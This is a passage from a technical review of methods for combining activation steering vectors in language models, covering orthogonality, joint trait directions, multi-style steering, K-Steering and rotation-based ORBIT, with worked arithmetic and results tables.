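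*PERSONA* (2026) suggests that one layer can be enough to combine two traits. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors at the same layer raised the scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector did alone. This matches the projection arithmetic. The outgoing and solitary vectors have a strongly negative cosine similarity c, so their difference gives a push of 1 − c along the outgoing direction, which is more than the outgoing vector's own push of 1.

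### Whether near-orthogonality explains the success

Kang and colleagues' vectors were close to orthogonal at every depth, except for a slight positive similarity between language and conciseness in late layers. They suggest that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to be combined, and that this slight overlap explains why language and conciseness combined less reliably. In the larger Qwen model, adding the safety-related vector lowered the score relative to language steering alone only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers.

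Nearly orthogonal directions barely cancel each other at the layer where they are added, but there are several reasons to doubt that near-orthogonality explains the results.

Kang and colleagues measured the overlap between vectors made from late layers, but they added the language vector at an early layer and the conciseness vector at a middle one, so the vectors that overlapped never entered the model. The overlap was also positive, which means the vectors would reinforce each other rather than cancel. A similarity of 0.1 would increase each push from 1 to 1.1, which might make the text worse if the push were already near its limit but would not weaken either attribute.

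All three pairs of attribute directions were also nearly orthogonal, as random pairs of vectors with thousands of entries usually are. A fair test would need pairs with a wide range of similarities, steered in the same way. A simpler possible explanation for the lower score of language and conciseness relative to prompting is that chat models are already good at following instructions to be brief or to answer in German.

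Personality steering shows more directly that orthogonal vectors can still interfere. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made vectors for the Big Five personality traits, then adjusted them until they were exactly orthogonal. They steered for one trait at a time and compared trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, under a positive and a negative push. When they steered Llama 3 8B for openness with the original vectors, openness was 3.1 points higher under the positive push than under the negative one, and neuroticism was 3.5 points lower. With the orthogonal vectors, these differences were 2.9 and 3.0 points. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced the largest unintended effect by 0.3 to 0.6 points for three of the five traits, increased it for one and left it unchanged for one.

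The judge model may cause some of these unintended effects, since it might score any warm, confident answer as both open and emotionally stable. But *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also reports that making trait vectors orthogonal barely changed the models' behaviour. Removing overlap between vectors is a common remedy for interference, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes it for vectors that share a layer.

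Two orthogonal vectors can affect the same behaviour because later layers may respond similarly to both. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for five traits of a Qwen model that can search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The vectors for eagerness to use tools and for willingness to take risks came from the same layer and were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.017). Both made the model ask the user for help less often, although the risk vector mostly stopped it from using any tools. All five vectors mainly changed whether the model acted independently or deferred to the user. If someone added two of them, their effects on this shared behaviour would probably add up, even if the vectors' cosine similarity was close to zero.

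A low similarity can also be an artefact of noise. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment hardly changed the effects of steering in either of the two models tested. Suppose two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.46, and each gains a random component of length one that is orthogonal to both vectors and to the other component. The dot product stays at 0.46, but both vectors are now √2 times as long, so their cosine similarity falls to 0.23. If the random components have no effect on the model, the vectors interfere exactly as before. Vectors made from few or noisy examples may therefore look more independent than they are.

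A strongly negative similarity between two directions is still a good reason to expect trouble, because adding them cancels part of each. A similarity near zero rules out this cancellation at the layer where they are added, but it is weak evidence of what later layers will do. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, near-orthogonality probably helped, but the choice of attributes may have mattered as much. A model can write almost any answer in German without changing its content, whereas greater openness and lower neuroticism often show in the same sentences.

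### A direction made for the combination

All these experiments start with separate vectors and test whether their sum works. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, instead made one direction directly from examples with both attributes, then measured how much of it the two single-attribute directions could account for.

Zai and colleagues use eight personality functions as their attributes, based on the work of the psychiatrist Carl Jung: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extroverted form. Psychologists have found little support for this scheme, and the researchers use it only as labels. They had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. The model under study then played each character and answered a questionnaire that scored every function.

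To make a direction for one function, the team took the ten characters who scored highest on it and the ten who scored lowest. The model answered five open-ended questions as each character, and the direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. To combine two functions, the team ranked the characters by the sum of their two scores and repeated the procedure. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tested one of these joint directions, for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, and it changed both questionnaire scores.

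They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single directions, u₁ and u₂, that comes closest to the joint direction u₁₂:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The weights w₁ and w₂ are those that make the remainder r as short as possible. All three directions have length one, so the length of r ranges from zero, when the joint direction is exactly a weighted sum of the other two, to one, when it is orthogonal to both. The table shows the average length of r over twelve combinations.

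| Vector to be explained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint direction for the same two functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Joint direction for two other functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Random vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A remainder of 0.38 means that the best weighted sum has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the joint direction, so the single directions explain most of it. But some of this agreement isn't specific to the combination, since directions for unrelated functions also have something in common. Their remainder of 0.77 corresponds to a similarity of 0.64, far above zero. In Gemma, the directions for two unrelated functions explain a joint direction as well as the correct two do in Llama, so Gemma's low remainder of 0.19 is weak evidence that it combines traits by addition.

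The remainder also varied between combinations. It was only 0.05 to 0.24 for introverted intuition with extroverted thinking, but 0.60 to 0.68 for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition. In Gemma, the best fit for the second pair gave extroverted intuition a weight of −0.69, so the joint direction pointed away from one of the two functions it was meant to represent.

An equal-weight sum may not fit the joint direction well even when the best weighted sum does. For the combination that Zai and colleagues used to steer Llama, the best weights were 0.93 for introverted thinking and 0.25 for extroverted intuition. Because all the directions have length one, these weights and the remainder of 0.37 imply a cosine similarity of roughly −0.14 between the two single directions. Their equal-weight sum would then have a similarity of about 0.77 with the joint direction, compared with 0.93 for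 the best weighted sum.

The unequal weights may partly come from how the team chose the characters. If scores for one function range over 60 points and scores for the other over only 10, ranking characters by the sum mostly ranks them by the first function. The joint direction would then resemble the first function's direction, however the model handles the combination.

The remainders are also hard to interpret without a measure of noise. Each direction comes from only 20 characters, and a different 20 would give a somewhat different direction. Some of this variation lies outside the plane of the two single directions, so r would have some length even if the model combined the functions by adding them perfectly. But a character that scores very high for one function may also rank near the top for the combination, in which case the same activations enter both directions and make r shorter.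 Making the same direction twice from separate sets of characters would show how large a remainder to expect from noise.

Zai and colleagues did not steer with the fitted sums, so nobody knows whether the missing part affects the output. It could have as little effect as the random vectors in the test of formality and politeness, or it could contain whatever makes the two functions work together. Steering with the joint direction, the fitted sum and the plain sum, all at the same length, would help to show which is true. Ideally, the test would measure behaviour as well as the model's questionnaire answers.

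## Up to four writing styles at once

The experiments so far combined traits from small sets, but a person who wants emails in their own voice may need many more. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the vectors alone, on new tasks, and in combinations of up to four. Some styles worked well alone, but every method of combining two styles weakened them, and most also made the text worse.

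Subbiah and colleagues used the persona-vector method to make each vector from responses that show a style and responses that avoid it. To choose the layer and strength, they tried layers 16 and 20 with whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5. They kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, then refined its coefficient in steps of 0.1. They tried each setting on only five questions, so some settings may have passed the coherence limit by chance.

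### Which styles worked

Six styles were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both: rhyme, screenplay, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often wrote incoherent text, while Llama more often wrote text without the style.

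Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that are common in the models' usual output and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but the experimenters add the same vector at every token. That vector might make verse more likely, but it contains no information about which word the next line has to rhyme with.

Whether a style affects the whole text doesn't explain every result. A screenplay format affects the whole text but steered badly, while a rhetorical question is a single sentence and steered well. Familiarity seems to explain more of the results, since chat models often write bullet points and numbered steps without being asked.

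Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also found large differences between styles when they steered Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours. Double spacing worked well, but steering for capital letters often did worse than asking for them in the prompt. Steering did best on personality traits, where it scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge about a person.

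### From short questions to summaries and emails

The style vectors came from responses to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. To test them on other tasks, Subbiah and colleagues used PLUME, a writing benchmark from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). Each simulated user in PLUME has a set of preferences that are meant to fit together. One user wants news summaries with a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book. The test had 125 summarization tasks and 100 email tasks.

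Many styles became weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, which had worked badly on short questions, became much stronger in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a strong personal style is less natural in a summary, which is usually impersonal. Summaries are also short, which may explain why tweet style improved.

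The judge changed with the task, so some of the differences may come from the scoring. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers to short questions from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The developers of the 0–100 judge had compared it with human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but not for writing styles. Subbiah and colleagues collected no human ratings.

### Four ways to combine vectors

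Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors for two styles, α₁ and α₂ their tuned coefficients, and u₁ and u₂ the same vectors scaled to length one. The study compared four methods:

- The orthogonalized sum removes the part of v₂ that lies along v₁ before adding: α₁v₁ + α₂[v₂ − (v₂ · u₁)u₁].
- The different-layers method adds α₁v₁ at the best layer for v₁ and α₂v₂ at the best layer for v₂. If both have the same best layer, v₂ moves down by one layer.
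- The tuned mean is (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) / 2.
- The mean of unit vectors is α(u₁ + u₂) / 2, with one coefficient α for all styles.

The orthogonalized sum and the tuned mean apply only when both vectors are at the same layer. When the styles have different best layers, both methods reduce to the different-layers method.

For the mean of unit vectors, Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the steering vectors at the chosen layer. In Qwen, α was 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20. In Llama, it was 4 and 8.

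### Results for two styles

The table shows the results for pairs of styles on the short questions. Scores are out of 100, and the loss is the drop from the single-style score, which averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Model | Method | Style 1 | Style 2 | Loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Orthogonalized | 45.2 | 48.3 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen | Different layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | 26.6 | 40.5 |
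| Qwen | Tuned mean | 43.2 | 47.6 | 29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit vectors, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit vectors, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Orthogonalized | 63.9 | 49.0 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama | Different layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Tuned mean | 61.9 | 42.8 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama | Unit vectors, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
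| Llama | Unit vectors, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The losses range from just over a fifth of the score for single styles to about half. Only the mean of unit vectors kept average coherence above 75. In Llama, it lost more of the style score than the three methods with tuned coefficients did. In Qwen, the mean of unit vectors at layer 20 beat all three on both measures. Steering at layer 16 instead produced almost perfectly coherent text that expressed the styles much less.

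Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors at different layers amplify each other, while adding them at one layer lets the model balance their effects. A simpler possible explanation is that the methods push with different strengths. The search chose each coefficient to give a single vector its strongest effect above the coherence limit, so adding another vector at full strength could easily ruin the text. With the mean of unit vectors, each of two styles gets a push of length α/2, the average length of a steering vector. This matches a coefficient of 1, the lowest whole number in the search.

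Suppose two orthogonal style vectors in Qwen each have length 29 and a tuned coefficient of 2. Adding both at full strength gives each style a push of 58, with a total length of 82. The mean of unit vectors at layer 20 gives each style a push of 29, with a total length of 41.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested the effect of strength on summed pairs of trait vectors in the same Qwen model. Halving the strength raised coherence from 45.8 to 90.1 without weakening the traits, whose average score went from 2.02 to 2.16 out of 10. Tuning the coefficients for each pair might therefore have prevented much of the incoherence in the style experiment.

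Strength may not fully explain the low coherence. The tuned mean also halves each push, yet its coherence in Qwen was only 47.9. If that score is averaged over pairs that include some with different best layers, some of these pushes were at full strength. Some single vectors also produced incoherent text in Qwen at their tuned settings.

Averaging style vectors can also keep what they share while partly cancelling what distinguishes them. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) made separate vectors for aspects of one author's writing, such as tone and structure. The vectors had a common part but conflicted in the rest, so Tran and colleagues used a weighted sum instead of a plain average. The sum gives more weight to entries that are large compared with the same entry in the other vectors, and to whole vectors that point in a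 similar direction to the others.

### Why orthogonalizing can weaken a style

Orthogonalizing is meant to stop two vectors from interfering, but it protects only one of them. Take the concise and expert tones from the previous section, whose cosine similarity was −0.45. Let a be the concise direction and b the expert direction, both of length one, and let c be their cosine similarity. Removing the part of b along a and adding the result to a gives

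a + (b − ca)

The projection on a rises by exactly 1, because the expert vector no longer has any component along a. The projection on b changes by

c + (1 − c²) = −0.45 + 0.80 = 0.35

After orthogonalizing, the concise vector still subtracts 0.45 along the expert direction, while the expert vector adds only 0.80 instead of 1, for a total of 0.35. The plain sum gives 0.55 along both directions, so orthogonalizing strengthens the concise tone and weakens the expert one. Reversing the order would favour the expert tone instead.

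| Cosine similarity | Method | Push on a | Push on b | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | Plain sum | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| −0.45 | Orthogonalized | 1 | 0.35 | 1.34 |
| 0.46 | Plain sum | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| 0.46 | Orthogonalized | 1 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

With a similarity of −0.45, the orthogonalized vector is also longer than the plain sum, so it may damage the text more. Scaling the plain sum to the same length would give a push of 0.70 on each tone. Orthogonalizing is more useful when the similarity is positive, because it reduces a push that would otherwise be too strong.

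Even then, the part that two vectors share may be useful. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found that making all their personality directions orthogonal substantially weakened steering, so they did this only for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, such as openness and extraversion (0.68). They steered for one trait at a time, so the loss came from changing the directions themselves, not from a conflict between them. They suggest that removing the shared part moves the directions away from the activations the model normally produces. Bhandari's 2026 experiment, described in the previous section, found a much smaller loss, so the size of the loss may depend on how the directions are made orthogonal.

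In the style experiment, the orthogonalized sum had the smallest loss in Llama, but its lead over the next two methods was about as large as the statistical uncertainty. In Qwen, it had no advantage. Ghasemi and colleagues tried a similar method on the concise and expert tones, using rotations instead of added vectors. Keeping only the perpendicular part of the later edit gave average scores of 6.69 and 6.78, depending on the order, compared with 6.84 for summing the edits. Neither method raised the score much above the 6.63 measured without steering.

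### Three and four styles

Subbiah and colleagues tested larger combinations on the summaries and emails. All the methods expressed the styles less strongly as the number of styles grew. With four styles, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. Conflicts between the styles are unlikely to explain all of the decline, since PLUME's preferences are meant to be compatible. For example, a summary in the style of a children's book can easily contain similes and ampersands.

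The methods with tuned coefficients produced incoherent text, but text steered with the mean of unit vectors became more coherent as styles were added, probably because the steering became weaker. Averaging weakens the push toward each style. With n orthogonal styles and a fixed α, it also shrinks the total push to a length of α/√n. In Qwen at layer 20, going from two styles to four reduces the push toward each style from 29 to 14.5 and the length of the total push from 41 to 29.

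Raising α would restore the styles, but it would also lengthen the total push. Keeping each push at 29 with four orthogonal styles requires a total push of length 58, twice as long as for one style. No value of α can keep both the individual pushes and the total length constant as styles are added.

Subbiah and colleagues expect that α needs new tuning whenever the number of styles changes, and they say they could not tune every setting. With two layers and five coefficients, each style has ten settings, so four styles have 10,000 combinations. Testing each combination on five questions would require 50,000 texts for a single set of styles. Their results therefore show how well a few simple formulas work, and a better choice of layers and coefficients might work better. At the settings they tried, the best compromise for several styles was the mean of unit vectors at layer 20 in Qwen and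 the tuned mean in Llama.

### Why other experiments had more success

Adding vectors at different layers produced largely incoherent text here, but it worked for Kang and colleagues, including in the same Llama model. One difference is that they added their language and conciseness vectors eight layers apart, at layers 6 and 14, while the style vectors were at most four layers apart and sometimes only one. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because van der Weij and colleagues also used neighbouring layers and still steered for two of five behaviours about as well as with single vectors.

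The choice of strength may matter more. Kang and colleagues chose the strength with the best harmonic mean of the intended effect and relevance, which penalizes any loss of relevance. Subbiah and colleagues looked for the strongest effect that kept coherence above a minimum, which tends to select settings close to that minimum. Van der Weij and colleagues kept their coefficients small.

The measurements also differ. Van der Weij and colleagues scored a single answer token, so their behaviour scores could not show whether longer text would become incoherent. Kang and colleagues generated longer text, but they scored it with a language classifier, which can recognise German even when the grammar is poor, and a token count, on which any short answer does well. Text has to meet a higher standard for a judge to find similes or a formal tone in it.

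*PERSONA* reports successfully combining two vectors with the same extraction method, the same Qwen model and one of the same layers. With the outgoing vector fixed at a coefficient of 1, changing the compassionate vector's coefficient from −1 to 2 raised agreeableness from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. So the method, model and layer don't by themselves prevent two vectors from working together. But this pair was easy to combine, because the model already scored 90.8 for compassion without steering and the coefficients were small.

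Subbiah and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and caution that larger ones may behave differently. Larger models tolerated stronger steering in Braun and colleagues' summarization experiments, so they might also better tolerate the longer steering vectors that several styles require.

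## Replacing the sum with a classifier or a rotation

The experiments on tones and styles gave each attribute one fixed vector, and problems appeared when several vectors were added to the same activation. K-Steering and ORBIT replace the fixed sum. K-Steering trains one classifier for all the attributes and uses it to compute a new steering vector for each activation. ORBIT rotates part of the activation toward a combined direction. Both papers test their methods on ToneBank, the source of the concise, expert and other tones in the earlier sections.

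### A classifier that supplies the push

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced K-Steering and two datasets in *Beyond Linear Steering*. ToneBank has 1,184 questions on topics from nutrition to personal finance that a model can answer in any of six tones: expert, casual, cautious, empathetic, concise or helpful. DebateMix has 978 debate questions and ten ways of arguing, such as citing a precedent or shifting the burden of proof. The team built these datasets because earlier tests had mostly combined separate datasets, so no single answer had to show two attributes.

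A model first answers questions under instructions for each tone, and the experimenters record its activation at the last token of each answer. They then train a small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to identify the tone from the activation. For an activation h, the network computes a score fₖ(h) for each tone k. To steer, the experimenters define

L(h) = −(average fₖ(h) over the wanted tones) + (average fₖ(h) over the unwanted tones)

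and change the activation to

h → h − α ∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so moving against it raises the scores of wanted tones and lowers those of unwanted ones. The number α sets how strong the steering is.

A single step of this kind still moves the activation in a straight line, but the direction depends on the activation, whereas a steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction. Suppose each activation consists of two positive numbers, and the score for an expert tone is the larger of the two. At (2, 1) the gradient of the score is (1, 0), so a step toward the expert tone raises the first number. At (1, 2) the gradient is (0, 1), so the step raises the second.

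Tones can still cancel with K-Steering. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so two wanted tones whose gradients point in opposite directions at some activation cancel there. The loss also uses only the average score, so scores of 10 and 0 are as good as 5 and 5, and one tone can rise while the other disappears. In an early post about the method, Luke Marks reported that one of three tones would sometimes "vanish". This happened occasionally with K-Steering and in most of the combinations tested with averaged vectors.

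The published algorithm also averages L over all the tokens in the text. Because the classifier scores each token separately, averaging only divides each token's push by the number of tokens, so a suitable α depends on how many tokens the experimenter processes together. Oozeer and colleagues argue that averaging lets the push depend on the whole sequence, which suits a property like tone, but the average doesn't mix information between tokens.

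### Several steps, and a reflection

In the multi-step form, the experimenter recomputes the gradient after each step, so the path can change direction. The steps may also shrink by a factor γ, so that step k has strength αγᵏ. In the example above, suppose the experimenter wants to reduce the expert score from the point (2, 1.5), where it is 2. One step of length 2 gives (0, 1.5), with a score of 1.5. With two steps of length 1, the first gives (1, 1.5). The second number is now larger, so the second step reduces it and gives (1, 0.5), with a score of 1.

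Oozeer and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B toward arguments from data and away from straw-man arguments. With strengths up to 1, the result generally improved over ten steps. The best results came from two steps at a strength of 2.6 or 3, but large strengths soon made the text incoherent. Across six pairs of debate styles, multi-step steering at one layer scored between 0.57 and 0.80 out of 1, about the same as a single step at every layer.

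For removing an attribute, the team uses a reflection. Let v be the gradient of the unwanted tone's score. The edit is

h → h − 2 [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

Projecting out v subtracts the bracketed amount once and leaves nothing along v. Subtracting it twice reverses the sign of the component along v, so with v = (1, 0), the activation (2, 1) becomes (−2, 1). The length stays the same, and there is no strength to tune. But the reflection also turns (−2, 1) into (2, 1), so an activation that already pointed away from the tone ends up pointing toward it.

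The reflection did better than ordinary projection for six of the ten debate styles. On ToneBank it did worse for five of the six tones and tied on the sixth. The largest gap was for the expert tone, where projection scored 0.703 and the reflection 0.428.

### K-Steering against averaged vectors

The main comparison used a single step at a single layer. The baseline averaged the difference-of-means vectors for the wanted attributes, each made from 100 pairs. For every combination and both methods, a binary search found the largest strength that kept the text coherent. Averaging shortens the vectors, but the search could raise the strength to about 1,000, so the shortening alone didn't put the baseline at a disadvantage.

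Oozeer and colleagues measured the effect with a separate classifier, which they trained on the model's final layer and did not use for steering. The table shows how much its probabilities for the wanted attributes rose on average.

| Wanted attributes | Method | OLMo, tones | Llama, tones | Mistral, tones | OLMo, debate | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averaged vectors | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
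| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Averaged vectors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Averaged vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering has the higher figure in 14 of the 15 comparisons, though two of its leads are only 0.01. The exception is Mistral with two tones, where the averaged vectors gained 0.12 and K-Steering gained 0.09. The paper's text nevertheless says K-Steering won for every model and number of attributes.

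On OLMo, the gain from K-Steering falls from 0.37 with one tone to 0.09 with three, probably in large part because of how the gain is measured. The classifier described in the paper gives probabilities that sum to one, so the average for three wanted tones can't exceed a third. If the test covers all six tones, the average before steering is a sixth, and perfect steering would gain 0.83 with one tone, 0.33 with two and 0.17 with three. By that standard, K-Steering achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of the possible gain, and the averaged vectors achieved 13%, 39% and 24%.

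It is less clear that readers would notice the difference. For each model, dataset and number of attributes, the team picked the combination with the largest gap between the methods' classifier scores and asked GPT-4o-mini which set of texts showed the attributes more strongly. Its choice matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases. Coin flips would match at least that often about 15% of the time, and agreement should have been easiest in these cases. With three attributes, GPT-4o-mini chose the texts produced with the averaged vectors in three of five cases.

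The layer where the classifier measures the effect also matters. In the early post, Marks measured it at layer 22 of Llama, the layer that the method edited. For many pairs of tones, the average probability rose from about 0.1 to above 0.95 with K-Steering, and only to about 0.3 with averaged vectors. In the paper, the classifier was at the final layer, and K-Steering's average gain for two tones in the same model was 0.17. The experiments differ in other ways too, but an activation edited to score high on one classifier will easily score high on a similar one trained at the same layer, whether or not the text changes.

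K-Steering left accuracy on 171 MMLU questions unchanged to three decimal places in both models tested, while averaged vectors lowered it by up to 4.5 points. K-Steering may have few side effects, or it may have steered the models too weakly to change a one-letter answer.

The advantage disappeared when the team steered at every layer. Across six pairs of debate styles, with one style wanted and the other unwanted, each method won twice and they tied twice. K-Steering averaged 0.75 and the ordinary vectors averaged 0.78. A fixed direction applied at every layer may therefore do as well as one recomputed for each activation, at least when the aim is to swap one style for another.

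### Steering by rotation

ORBIT builds on *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), a method for single attributes. That paper starts from the fact that most current models rescale activations just before each attention block and each MLP. Rescaling discards the activation's length, so steering ends up changing mostly its angle. An angle also has the same meaning at every layer, unlike a coefficient.

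The method picks a plane in activation space. Its first axis, b₁, is the attribute's difference of means, and its second, b₂, is at right angles to the first. If the part of an activation inside this plane has length ρ, and h⊥ is everything outside it, the edit is

h → h⊥ + ρ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, let the activation be (3, 4, 5) and the plane be spanned by the first two axes. The part in the plane is (3, 4), which has length 5. An angle of 0 degrees gives (5, 0, 5), which expresses the attribute as strongly as possible without changing that length. An angle of 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 5), with nothing along b₁, and 180 degrees gives (−5, 0, 5).

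Vu and Nguyen show that, once the lengths are equalised, adding a vector and projecting out a direction are both special cases of rotation. Adding turns the activation toward the direction by less than 180 degrees, and projecting out turns it until it is at exactly 90 degrees to the direction. Both rotations happen in a plane that contains the activation, so the plane differs from token to token, whereas Angular Steering uses one fixed plane. An adaptive version rotates only the activations that already point toward the attribute, which helps keep the text coherent when the aim is to suppress that attribute.

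### One rotation for several attributes

Rotating for one attribute and then for another has the same problem as projecting out two overlapping directions in turn, because the second rotation can undo part of the first. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore combine the attributes before rotating. ORBIT works in five steps:

1. Take the two axes of every attribute's plane and find an orthonormal basis for the space they span together. With n attributes, this shared subspace has at most 2n dimensions.
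2. For each token, compute a gate for each attribute, gₖ = max(0, −h · dₖ), where dₖ is the attribute's difference of means scaled to length one. The gate is zero if the activation already has a positive projection on dₖ, and otherwise equals the size of the negative projection.
3. Add the directions, weighted by their gates, and scale the result to length one. This is the target t.
4. Replace the part of the activation inside the shared subspace with a vector of the same length along t, and leave the rest alone.
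5. Optionally, add a small extra push for each attribute whose gate is open.

Suppose two tones lie along the first two axes. For simplicity, this example ignores the second axis of each plane. The activation (−3, −4, 5) has gates of 3 and 4, so the target is (0.6, 0.8) and the result is (3, 4, 5). Both projections change sign, while the third number and the total length stay the same.

The rotation can remove a tone that the activation already expresses. The activation (4, −3, 5) already expresses the first tone, so only the second gate opens and the target is (0, 1). The published equations then give (0, 5, 5), which reduces the projection on the first tone from 4 to 0. The paper also mentions that the rotation may take place in a single attribute's plane when only one gate is open, which would avoid this loss.

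ORBIT edits the rescaled copies of the activation that go into attention and the MLP. It doesn't edit the residual stream, so the rotation affects later layers only through what these blocks write to the stream. ORBIT repeats the edit before every attention and MLP block, so at 56 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Ghasemi and colleagues think this repetition explains much of ORBIT's success, because rotations, unlike additions, can be repeated without making activations longer and longer.

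A rotation can only redistribute the part of an activation that already lies in the subspace. If an activation were spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, a four-dimensional subspace would hold about 4% of its length. The optional boost is meant to address this. It is ordinary addition with a strength that varies by token, and it no longer keeps the activation's length constant.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the boost. Ghasemi and colleagues varied its size for pairs of character traits in Qwen2.5-7B. In the same sweep, the model scored 2.13 out of 10 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone, and 3.51 with rotation and the usual boost. Less than a quarter of the gain therefore came from the rotation. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57.

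### A score that requires every attribute to improve

An average can hide the loss of one attribute behind a large gain in another, so Ghasemi and colleagues introduced a measure called geometric gain. If Δₖ is the change in the judge's score for attribute k, its size is the geometric mean of the absolute changes:

(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δₙ|)^(1/n)

The sign is positive if every attribute improved and negative otherwise. Changes of 4 and 1 give a gain of 2, and changes of 4 and −1 give −2.

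Positive scores are easy to interpret, because a small gain in any attribute pulls the whole score down. Negative scores are harder to interpret. For example, changes of 1 and −1 give a score of −1, which ranks above the score for changes of 4 and −1, even though the first attribute improved less and the second did equally badly.

### ORBIT's results

The team compared ORBIT with summed vectors and K-Steering on five of ToneBank's tones, leaving out "helpful". GPT-4o-mini scored each target tone from 0 to 10.

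| Model | Tones | Unsteered | Summed vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 | 7.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
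| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |

ORBIT does best with one or two tones, but with three the plain sum does slightly better in two of the three models. Ghasemi and colleagues' other measures show that the three wanted tones did not all improve together, although they infer from ORBIT's positive geometric gain in every setting that all the wanted attributes did. In Llama 3.2 3B, only 48% of the wanted tones improved in an average answer (35% for the sum), and the tone that did worst lost 0.99 points, the same as with the sum.

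The team also tested combinations of four and five tones in Llama 3.1 8B. ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, while the sum scored 4.64 and 4.58. They published no unsteered scores for these combinations, but the unsteered model had scored 5.16 with three tones, so ORBIT may not have strengthened the tones at all.

ORBIT had a much clearer lead on TraitFactory, a second dataset that Ghasemi and colleagues made for character traits and used to test deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. With three traits at once, ORBIT scored between 3.18 and 3.83 in the three models, compared with 1.84 to 2.33 for summed vectors and 1.79 to 1.92 without steering. Coherence stayed near 90 out of 100. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the methods in the same order for two and three traits in the Qwen model.

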